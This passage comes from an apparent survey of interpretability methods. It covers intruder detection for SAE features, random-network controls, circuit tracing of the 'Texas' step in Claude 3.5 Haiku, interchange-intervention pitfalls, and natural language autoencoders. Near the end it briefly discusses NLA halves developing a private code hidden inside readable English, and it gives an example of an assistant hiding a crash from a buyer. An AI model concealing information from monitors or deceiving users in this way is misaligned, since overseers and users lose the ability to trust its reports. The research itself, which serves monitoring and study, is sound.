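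In the preprint, human accuracy at finding intruders correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores, both of which depend on labels. The methods partly agree about which features are interpretable. Bad labels could explain some of the disagreement, as Paulo and Belrose would expect. But in detection, unlike the other two methods, the judge sees no marks on the tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the label.

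### Cheaper judges and weaker activations

Intruder detection needs a capable judge. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, found the intruder only 27 percent of the time. As a faster alternative, Paulo and Belrose tried an embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector so that similar passages get similar vectors. They take a new activating passage *q*₊ and compare it with *N* activating examples *e*⁺ and *N* non-activating examples *e*⁻:

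Δ₊ = (1/*N*) [ Σ cos(*q*₊, *e*⁺ᵢ) − Σ cos(*q*₊, *e*⁻ᵢ) ]

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If the new passage has an average similarity of 0.62 to the activating examples and 0.48 to the non-activating ones, Δ₊ is 0.14, and the passage is closer to its own group. The same formula with the groups exchanged gives Δ₋ for a new non-activating passage. The score over many such comparisons is the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

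In the preprint, this method also did better on strongly activating passages than on weakly activating ones, but its scores correlated with the human intruder scores at only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small embedding model failed to use the marks and compared whole passages, although often only a single word mattered. For the final version, they fine-tuned a larger embedding model on marked passages from about 300 features that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, so the choice of training data depended on labels. An embedding model trained this way may be least reliable on features that are hard to put into words, which are the ones a test without labels is meant to cover.

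Another variation tests whether a feature means the same thing at every activation strength. All five passages activate the feature, but four come from one decile of activation strength and the intruder from another. If the feature is either on or off and has one meaning, the judge should do no better than chance. If it represents something that comes in degrees, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than neighboring ones, regardless of which decile supplies the intruder.

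Llama 3.1 70B judged 3,700 features, and the results fit neither pattern. It did best, at 51 percent, when the four passages came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest. With the deciles reversed, accuracy fell to about 13 percent, which is worse than guessing. One possible reason is that weakly activating passages have little in common, so the strongly activating one looks like the most typical of the five and the judge picks another. From Llama's results, Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features can't be both on-or-off and limited to one meaning. In the preprint, the embedding method could barely tell deciles apart, scoring close to 0.5 even for distant ones, except in comparisons with the highest decile, where scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.70.

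The four passages in the ordinary test always come from the same decile, so a feature could get a perfect score even if it is about fraud when strongly active and about haggling when weakly active.

### What a correct answer can rest on

Intruder detection removes the written label, along with the mistakes that one model makes in writing it and another makes in reading it. The judge may still form a label silently. For example, a judge who picks passage 3 in the trial above has probably thought of a word such as "fraud". A high score therefore doesn't show that the feature's meaning can't be put into words.

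Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, found a hint that model judges rely on words. They used intruder detection on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. On control cases each involving a single amino acid, the judge's accuracy was 17 percent when it could write up to 16 tokens and 97 percent when it could write up to 512. The short limit may have cut off its answers, but the longer one also let it describe the pattern before choosing.

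Of 141 features, 17 passed, meaning that the judge, Claude, found the intruder in at least half the trials. The main result is that a simple rule that compared only the marked amino acids did slightly better than Claude overall (36 percent against 34 percent), and 16 of the 17 features also passed under the rule. The judge's prompt included an instruction to start from the identity of the amino acids, which probably contributed to this result. Still, a feature can pass because of an obvious surface property even if its activity depends on something more specific.

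Labels were useful for finding that more specific pattern. Claude wrote a label for each of the 17 features in a separate step, and the researchers tested the labels against databases of known protein sites. Of the 16 labels whose claims about context they could test, 11 held up. According to its label, one feature responded to the amino acid histidine in a particular three-part sequence. It was active on 9 of the 23 such sequences in the data, and on no other histidine in the proteins that contained the sequence. The intruder test could have passed this feature just because the judge saw four marked histidines, while the label made a narrower claim that the researchers could check.

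Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing intruders with the same amino acid, which would serve the same purpose as the near misses in the "Colorado" example. Even then, a rare mode would barely lower the score. About 2 percent of the Colorado neuron's strong activations are on "tornado", so a trial with four activating passages has an 8 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁴) of including a tornado passage. The judge would then see two odd passages and might pick the wrong one half the time, which would lower the neuron's score by about four points, to 96 percent.

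Intruder detection also begins with text that activates the feature, so it can't reveal relevant text that the feature misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* describes a test for such misses that needs no label either. GPT-4.1-mini sees 15 activating passages and writes ten new ones like them, and the researchers count how many activate the feature. They tested 2,061 features from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

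The new passages that failed do not appear to have been poor imitations. Human judges compared 62 of them with real activating examples and rated 79 percent "indistinguishable", against 83 percent for genuine activating passages. In early trials, adding a label to the examples in the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

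### Features of a random network

A test that picks out learned features should give low scores to a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked this for label scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the randomized models. They had Llama 3.1 70B write labels for 100 features from each and scored the labels by fuzzing and detection.

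For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the randomized versions did worse. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that repeats of the same token had different vectors. Scores then fell close to chance.

The control suggests an explanation. A randomized network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, and an SAE can find a direction for that word. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of the total activation that falls on token *t*, the spread is the entropy

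*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

A feature that is active only on "Thursday" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, as expected if features there respond to more abstract things, but tended to stay low in the randomized models.

So the label scores may have been accurate, since a feature labeled "Thursday" in a random network is active on "Thursday". But a high score doesn't show that the model learned the feature or uses it for anything. Heap and colleagues stress that they have shown only that average scores don't reveal a difference between trained and random networks, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained ones.

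They did not try intruder detection, but removing the label is unlikely to help. If a feature is active on a single word, all four activating passages have the same word marked, which makes the intruder very easy to spot. A researcher who wants to use either kind of test as evidence of learning should also run it on a randomized copy of the model and report both scores.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar doubt about the choice of directions. The researchers left the language models intact and restricted the SAEs. They fixed the feature directions at random values in some versions, and let training move them only a short way from a random start in others. The restricted SAEs had label scores of about 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. These SAEs also matched ordinary ones on a test in which researchers use features to make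 targeted changes to a model's output (0.73 against 0.72). That test doesn't rely on anyone's description of a feature, but it still didn't separate learned directions from largely random ones.

This fits Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding in BERT that random directions had patterns in their top examples about as often as neurons did. A direction can respond to a recognizable kind of text, and even be useful for steering the output, without being a unit the model itself uses.

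### Texts written to activate a direction

All of these tests depend on what is in the corpus. If it contains no good example of what a feature responds to, the strongest passages will be misleading. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write the examples. They call it a MAEM, for "maximally-activating example metamodel". It is a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, that takes a direction *v* as input and writes a short text *x*. The original model then reads the text, and the score is

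*s*(*v*, *x*) = maxₜ cos(*v*, *h*ₜ(*x*))

where *h*ₜ(*x*) is the activation at token *t* in layer 42. The MAEM first learned from pairs of directions and matching texts, and then reinforcement learning rewarded it for higher scores. Nobody had to label anything, and anyone with access to the model can check a text by running the model on it.

The researchers tested the MAEM on 512 features from an SAE that was not used in training. For 89 percent of the features, at least one of eight texts activated the feature, and for 31 percent, the best text activated it more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens. The MAEM did worse on rare features, where the success rate was 62 percent, and on features that respond to position in a list or table. For 6.5 percent of the features, all 64 attempts failed.

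It also matched activations from new text better than a search of the corpus did. Its average similarity was 0.80 with a single attempt, compared with 0.60 for the search. Natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words, scored between the two.

Strong examples did not lead to good labels, though. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote labels from the MAEM's texts, a judge using them recognized only 38 percent of the passages that activated a feature, compared with 71 percent for labels written from corpus passages, because the MAEM's texts for a given feature are too similar to each other. For example, one feature responds to verbs of scientific discovery, such as "found" and "revealed". The MAEM's best four texts for it were all about an analysis that had turned up many compounds, and the resulting label described that stock sentence. The judge's accuracy was 62 percent with this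 label and 88 percent with a label written from the more varied corpus passages.

Running the model on those four texts confirms that each one activates the feature, but not whether the verb, the compounds or the large number causes the activation. The same problem came up when De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave the MAEM a steering vector built from examples of structured lists. All 64 of its texts were lists, but the items were about politics, and the model that had to name the concept based its answer on the subject and got it wrong. To find the cause, someone would have to suspect that the format mattered, and then measure the activation on a shopping list and on a political essay.

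## Testing the label "Texas" by changing the model's internal state

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or memorized the answer from similar sentences in its training data. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model for the intermediate step and labeled what they found "Texas". They then replaced it with "California" to see whether the answer would change to Sacramento.

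### A graph of a substitute model

*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), describes the method. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each token. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the neuron blocks. It works like the transcoder that Paulo and Belrose used on Pythia, except that each feature can contribute to the output of its own block and every later one. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token.

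Replacing the neuron blocks with the transcoder produces a replacement model that only roughly imitates the original. For a smaller research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. It keeps the original's attention patterns and adds fixed error terms to correct what the transcoder got wrong. Its output on that prompt matches the original's exactly, though it may get there by different steps.

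An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs. The arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is the activation of *s* and *w* is how much the input to *t* rises for each unit of *a*. If *a* is 4 and *w* is 0.5, the arrow adds 2 to the input of *t*. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the parts with the most influence on the output and sort the remaining features into groups by hand.

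One of these groups is labeled "Texas". Its members are active in various contexts related to the state (one responds to Texas law and government), and none is specific to Dallas or Austin. The researchers judged that on this prompt they together represent Texas in general. Other groups were labeled "Dallas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote the answer "Austin". An arrow also runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two steps.

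### Replacing Texas with California

The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They settled the labels and groups first. Then they inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to −2 times their original values. The figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* give the most likely next tokens:

| Inhibited group | Next token |
| --- | --- |
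| None | Austin 98% |
| Dallas | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% |
| Texas | no clear answer (Austin 6%) |
| say a capital | Texas 76% |
| capital | Texas 66% |
| state | Austin 91% |

To test a swap, the researchers built a second graph from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a "California" group in it. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited "Texas" and activated "California" with a strength factor of 2. Haiku answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97 percent. Features from a prompt about Savannah produced "Atlanta" (78 percent). Swapping in British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire produced "Victoria", "Beijing" and "Constantinople", but these swaps needed a factor of 8. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that places other than US states may fit less naturally into the mechanism.

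The researchers grouped the features by reading each one's top examples and the tokens it promotes. They also used the groups' labels to describe the result as two-step reasoning. The measurements did not depend on the labels, so Sacramento's probability would still have been 97 percent if the researchers had called the groups T and C.

Even the predictions could have been made without the labels. Haiku answers "Sacramento" on the Oakland prompt, "Atlanta" on the Savannah prompt, and so on. Someone who had never seen a label could have guessed that copying features from a prompt would make Haiku give that prompt's answer, and would have been right all five times.

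### The general form of the test

To run this kind of test, a researcher states what should change, intervenes, makes control interventions that should not have the same effect, and measures the outputs. In the Dallas case, the "state" group served as a rough control, because inhibiting it by the same factor left "Austin" at 91 percent. A stricter control would inhibit randomly chosen features that match the "Texas" group in number and activity. In another experiment, on rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues varied where they intervened. Steering the features for a planned rhyme changed the last word of the line only when they steered at the line break before that line.

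Researchers have to make the prediction before the experiment because it is easy to find a plausible explanation for a result afterwards. Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for "ends in 6" while Haiku was adding 36 and 59. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself in the ones column. By the same logic, inhibiting "ends in 9" should have made the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91.

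Three interventions cover most cases. Let *x* be an activation, and let *f* be the strength of a feature with direction *d*. Ablation removes the feature:

*x*′ = *x* − *f d*

Steering adds a chosen amount α of a direction, which may be a feature's or may come from elsewhere, such as two versions of an edited explanation:

*x*′ = *x* + α *d*

An interchange intervention runs the model on two inputs, called the base and the source, and gives the base the value that the source has. For a direction *v* of length 1,

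*x*′(base) = *x*(base) + [*v*·*x*(source) − *v*·*x*(base)] *v*

The Dallas experiment is steering, because the researchers chose the strengths −2 and 2 instead of copying the values from the Oakland prompt. It otherwise resembles an interchange, with Dallas as the base and Oakland as the source.

The effect of an intervention is the change in some measure of the output, such as the score for "Sacramento" minus the score for "Austin". An explanation is then faithful within a tolerance ε if, for every intervention in a stated set,

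|predicted effect − observed effect| ≤ ε

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) has a similar definition, which requires an interpretation's output to be within a tolerance of the output of the circuit it describes. It also notes that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. An explanation can be faithful in this sense even if nobody understands it.

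The theory of causal abstraction applies the same idea to a whole algorithm. Haiku's algorithm might be "look up the city's state, then look up the state's capital". If we run this algorithm on Dallas but replace the state it finds with Oakland's, it returns Sacramento. Under the strict definition in *Parasite Features* (2026), a network matches the algorithm if some set of neurons can play the role of "state", so that swapping them gives the algorithm's answer for every pair of base and source. Few networks meet this standard, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, mention accuracies of around 85 percent for one language model's reasoning on a simple task.

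### The features belong to the substitute

The transcoder's features may not correspond to anything in Haiku. Šekrst and Geld compare the replacement model to a model organism in biology, which researchers use to draw conclusions about another species by assuming the two are similar. They reply that Haiku itself answered "Sacramento", and that a replacement model that misrepresented Haiku's computation would tend to predict effects that Haiku does not show. They think this reduces the problem but does not remove it.

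How much it reduces the problem depends on which effect is measured. Ameisen and colleagues hold the neuron blocks' outputs fixed up to a chosen layer while they intervene. If the graph has an arrow from feature A to feature B in that range, the change in B follows from the arithmetic, so it confirms nothing. The real test is whether B then changes C and C changes the output. The researchers also usually tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect, which makes success more likely.

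Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. But when the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the results were similar one layer later and diverged more with each further layer. Long chains in a graph are therefore less trustworthy than short ones.

A correlation of 0.72 is also higher than some other calculated estimates achieve. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attribution scores, which estimate a feature's importance without intervening on the model. They trained probes on the features of an SAE for GPT-2 Small to tell positive from negative film reviews, and used three standard methods to score each feature's contribution to a probe's classification. Then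 they steered 116 features one at a time and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

For the more complex of the two probes, the methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the steering effects at 0.28 at best. None of the methods reliably predicted the direction of those effects. The scores also distinguished the features that changed when a sentence gained an emotional clause (an AUROC of 0.79), but were close to chance for those that changed when a sentence lost its only emotional word (0.52). So agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that they are right. The comparison is a little unfair, because the methods scored influence on the probe while the steering test measured influence on the model's next word.

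Another option is to build a model that needs no substitute. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B with a layer of concepts just before the output. Each possible word's score is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and a remainder, so suppressing a concept edits the model's own computation. But the concepts' names come from an automated annotator and can be wrong. The concept layer also does not show how earlier layers arrived at a concept.

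### Edits outside the normal range

Lindsey and colleagues set the "Texas" features to −2 times their values, although a transcoder feature's activation is never negative in ordinary use. Ameisen and colleagues explain that setting features to zero often changes the output too little, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. But an oversized edit can put the model into a state that no text would produce, and its behavior there may not reflect how it normally works.

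The table above may contain an example. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced the activity of the "Texas" group to zero, and Haiku named other state capitals. Directly inhibiting "Texas" pushed the group's activity below zero, and Haiku gave no clear answer, even though the "say a capital" features stayed fully active. The two interventions differ in other ways, so the negative values may not be why Haiku gave no clear answer.

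Researchers can address this objection by using activation values that occur naturally. They can copy activations from a real source prompt, as in an interchange intervention, and report the effect at several strengths. If the California swap works at the strength the features have on the Oakland prompt, the objection is much weaker. It applies more to the Byzantine Empire swap, which uses a factor of 8.

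### A swap that works through a dormant pathway

Natural values do not remove every risk. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an interchange intervention on a single direction can succeed by opening a route that the network does not otherwise use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. From the input *x* it computes three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is

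0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The third value carries the number to the output. The first is disconnected, meaning the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0, but changing it would change the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A researcher swaps along *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), a direction that does not involve the third value. The source exceeds the base by 4/√2 along *v*, so the formula adds (2, 2, 0) to the base's hidden values and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if *v* had carried the number. This happens because the disconnected value differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the swap adds half of that difference to the dormant value.

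Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In their example, Mary and John go to a store, and the model has to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads pass later layers information about which name appears twice, and that the neuron block in layer 8 contributes little. The researchers searched both that block and the running total after layer 8, which all later layers use, for the direction that, when swapped, most shifted the model's preference toward "John". The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

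| Swapped part | Neuron block | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| Best direction | 47% | 141% |
| Best direction, minus its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the neuron block, swapping one direction had a large effect, but swapping the whole activation, which includes that direction, had almost none. Most of the effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero. The direction in the running total passed both checks.

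Wu and colleagues object to calling this an illusion. They argue that it reflects how networks spread information over many neurons, and that the third row is a bad test because it can also reject a good direction. They apply this test to the third hidden value in the copying network, which does carry the number. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

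That result depends on a choice of scale. The swap formula is for directions of length 1, and the remainder has a length of about 0.45. When the remainder is rescaled to length 1, it moves the output all the way to 5. But the rescaled remainder of the misleading direction does the same, so in this small network the check cannot distinguish a good direction from a bad one.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the swap in the neuron block changed GPT-2's answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, and they count this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component that halves the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

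This dispute doesn't undermine the check in the first row, and one could apply it to Haiku by copying whole activations from the Oakland prompt. If the answer remained "Austin", the success of the smaller swap would be suspicious. The Dallas experiment is less exposed to the problem than the search in GPT-2 was, because the transcoder's features write to the outputs of the neuron blocks, after the weights that created the disconnected part in GPT-2, and nobody trained them to make a swap succeed.

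### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Each swap so far has involved a direction or a group of features. In causal abstraction, researchers can also look for the algorithm's variables after transforming the activation with an alignment map, which is a learned, invertible function. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition also allows nonlinear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the maps are unrestricted.

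For example, suppose a model has only memorized a list of cities and capitals and computes nothing about states. Its activation still differs from city to city. A sufficiently complicated map could therefore contain its own list of cities and states, and convert the activation for Dallas into a set of outputs that includes "Texas". If a researcher changed that output to "California" and ran the map backwards, the map could return an activation that makes the model answer "Sacramento". The swap would succeed even though the information about states was in the map and not in the model.

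*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) summarizes the theorem's conditions: the network must solve the task, be large enough to fit the algorithm, and lose little information from layer to layer. The paper adds that such maps might be impossible to learn in practice, and that even an extravagant map gives perfect control over the network. A successful swap would therefore still be evidence about effects, but it would not show which steps the network takes. It also would not show where the network represents each variable, a limitation that *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out for agreement under interventions generally.

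The usual reply is to limit the map, for instance to linear functions, and to test it on cases not used to choose it. Sutter and colleagues accept that some assumption about how models encode information is necessary, but see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. In the Dallas experiment, the researchers added and subtracted fixed directions that the transcoder had learned from general text, so the method is unlikely to have supplied the geographic information itself. The researchers did choose the groups by hand, which gave them some freedom, but much less than an unrestricted map would have.

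### What the "Texas" group might represent

The swaps support a strong effect claim about one sentence. Changing the "Texas" group changed Haiku's answer predictably, and when the group was inhibited, the shortcut from Dallas to Austin was not enough to preserve the answer. The claim may not extend to other sentences. Lindsey and colleagues chose this one because the method worked on it, and they say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

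The content claim is less secure. The group might represent the state of Texas or something narrower, such as "the place whose capital is Austin". All five swaps would have produced the same results in both cases, because every source prompt asked for a capital. Comparing the group's activity on Dallas, Houston and El Paso would not distinguish these possibilities either, for the reason Šekrst and Geld gave.

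A different source prompt could distinguish these readings. A researcher could take the "California" features from the sentence "The largest city in the state containing Oakland is", which the model should complete with "Los Angeles", and put them into the Dallas sentence. The answer should be "Sacramento" if the features represent California, but "Los Angeles" if they merely carry the source prompt's answer. Here the label leads to a prediction that the rule without labels does not. The researcher could also make the original swap in a sentence about the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the replaced group represents Texas, the answer should change from "Houston" to "Los Angeles", but if the group only concerns capitals, the answer should stay the same.

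Each such test would rule out some interpretations and leave others, but the right answers are known in advance from geography. Anyone who knows what a state is can work out what should change when Texas is replaced with California. For a feature labeled "deception", researchers would first have to agree on how a model should behave differently if the feature represented deception rather than, say, role-playing.

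## Natural language autoencoders and the reconstruction test

Testing the label "Texas" took a lot of manual work on a single prompt. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that turns an activation directly into a few short paragraphs of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which is a pair of language models. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone.

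The method combines the two standards that earlier cases applied separately. An NLA produces words, as an automated labeler does, but those words are shaped by a score for the accuracy of a numerical prediction, and no reader judges whether they are true. Scoring an explanation this way is called a reconstruction test.

### Models that answer questions about activations

Earlier methods also put activations into words. A language model can sometimes do this without special training if a researcher inserts an activation into its prompt, but training makes it much better. One trained version is the activation oracle, a lightly retrained copy of the model under study that answers questions such as "What language is this text in?" Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, explains how it works. The prompt contains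 a placeholder token. After the oracle's second layer, a fixed rule scales the activation *x* to the length of the oracle's own state *r* at that token and adds the two:

*r*′ = *r* + ‖*r*‖ × *x* / ‖*x*‖

The oracle then writes its answer as any language model would. It is trained on questions with known answers. Some are about a hidden system prompt, some ask for a yes-or-no classification, and some ask for the text just before or after the activation.

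This training can only cover things that researchers already know how to verify. The question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether the model thinks a user is Russian might say yes because that is a plausible reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10 percent in either direction. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented a rationale about memorable brand names. An NLA gets no question, so its prompt contains no hint of what the researcher expects to find.

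### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study, which stays frozen. The verbalizer's prompt asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector, and the activation replaces one token in that prompt. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, which was usually about two-thirds of the way through the Claude models. It reads the verbalizer's explanation inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear adjustment turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

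Plain copies of the model do badly at this. A verbalizer that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense, and in some early experiments the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict the next words. One text about Korean history broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude's list included the need to finish the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbalizer learned to write such lists from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list.

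Claude saw the texts but not the activations, and was instructed to focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'". The verbalizer therefore learned to write in the style of one model's guesses about another's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026), a commentary on the method, argues that every explanation partly reflects Opus 4.5's idea of how a model thinking aloud would sound.

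Reinforcement learning comes next and needs no summaries. At each step, the verbalizer writes explanations *z* for a batch of activations, and the reconstructor *R* tries to rebuild each activation. Both models train to reduce the same loss:

loss = average of ‖*x* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with its weights moving in the direction that shrinks the error. The verbalizer affects the error only through its choice of words, so it learns by trial and reward. Explanations that lead to better reconstructions become more likely. In practice, its objective has two parts:

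objective = −log ‖*x* − *R*(*z*)‖² − β × *D*

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's word choices have moved from those it would have made just after the warm start, and β is the weight on this penalty. With the loss alone, the verbalizer could score well using any string of symbols that the reconstructor could decode. The warm start makes the text readable, and the penalty on *D* helps keep it readable.

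### What the reconstruction score measures

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). If *x̂* is the reconstruction and *x̄* is the average of all the activations, then

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)

A reconstructor that ignores the explanation and always returns the average gets an FVE of 0, and a perfect one gets 1. For example, suppose there are only two activations, each made of two numbers instead of thousands: (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their average is (0, 0), so always guessing the average gives a squared error of 1 for each. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), each squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4, and the FVE is 1 − 0.4/1 = 0.6.

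The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An FVE of 0.6 does not mean that 60 percent of the claims in the explanations are true. Suppose the activation of the car dealer's model is (1, 0) when it denies the crash. If the reconstructor produced (0.8, 0.6) from both "the assistant is hiding a crash" and "a buyer asks about a hatchback", the two explanations would earn the same reward.

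A reconstructor can reach a fairly high FVE without an explanation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that saw only the last 12 tokens of the original text. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the activations at 12 consecutive tokens. A verbalizer could therefore achieve a fairly high FVE by copying the end of the text. The Claude NLAs do sometimes quote their source, but quotations don't make up most of their explanations.

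True information can also fail to improve the score. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small example. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and an explanation correctly rules out the last two. The reconstructor has to return a single vector of length 1, and its lowest possible expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the remaining candidates. That average is (0, 0) with or without the explanation, so the error stays at 2.

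### Evidence that the words carry information

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations on five prediction tasks whose answers they knew in advance. A grader model tried to complete each task by reading the explanations. In one task, described by Bazzani and Mossing, the model under study had read about 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to one option. The square marked either the correct option every time or a wrong one every time, and the grader had to determine which from the explanations. In other tasks, the grader classified the text or picked out its true continuation. According to Lek and colleagues, the Claude NLAs scored about 78 to 86 percent on classification and 93 to 98 percent on continuations.

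Scores rose during training on all five tasks, though sometimes only slightly. On classification, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83 to 86 percent. Checking against known answers does not depend on the reconstructor, so these results are good evidence that the words carry information about the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model simply reading the original text would probably do well too.

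Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that Qwen3-8B could not report from the text. They used 32 wordings of a prompt to ask the model for a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's author. With nearly every wording, Qwen3-8B guessed better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text. The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the advantage of using the explanations may shrink or vanish for stronger models.

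Their results also weaken the case that better reconstruction means more useful explanations. All scores improved over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. Scores stayed flat on the only task about why the model had behaved as it did, which was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused its wrong answer.

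The two halves might also develop a private code, in which the explanation looks like English but the reconstructor relies on something else, such as the order of the snippets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the snippets, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. Denamganaï later gave explanations to a reconstructor from a different family of NLAs, and found signs of a private code in one of two open-model NLAs.

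### A rhyme and a reward

These tasks show that a reader can learn something from the explanations, but not that the model uses the states they describe. To test whether it does, the researchers edited explanations and used the edits to steer Claude Opus 4.6.

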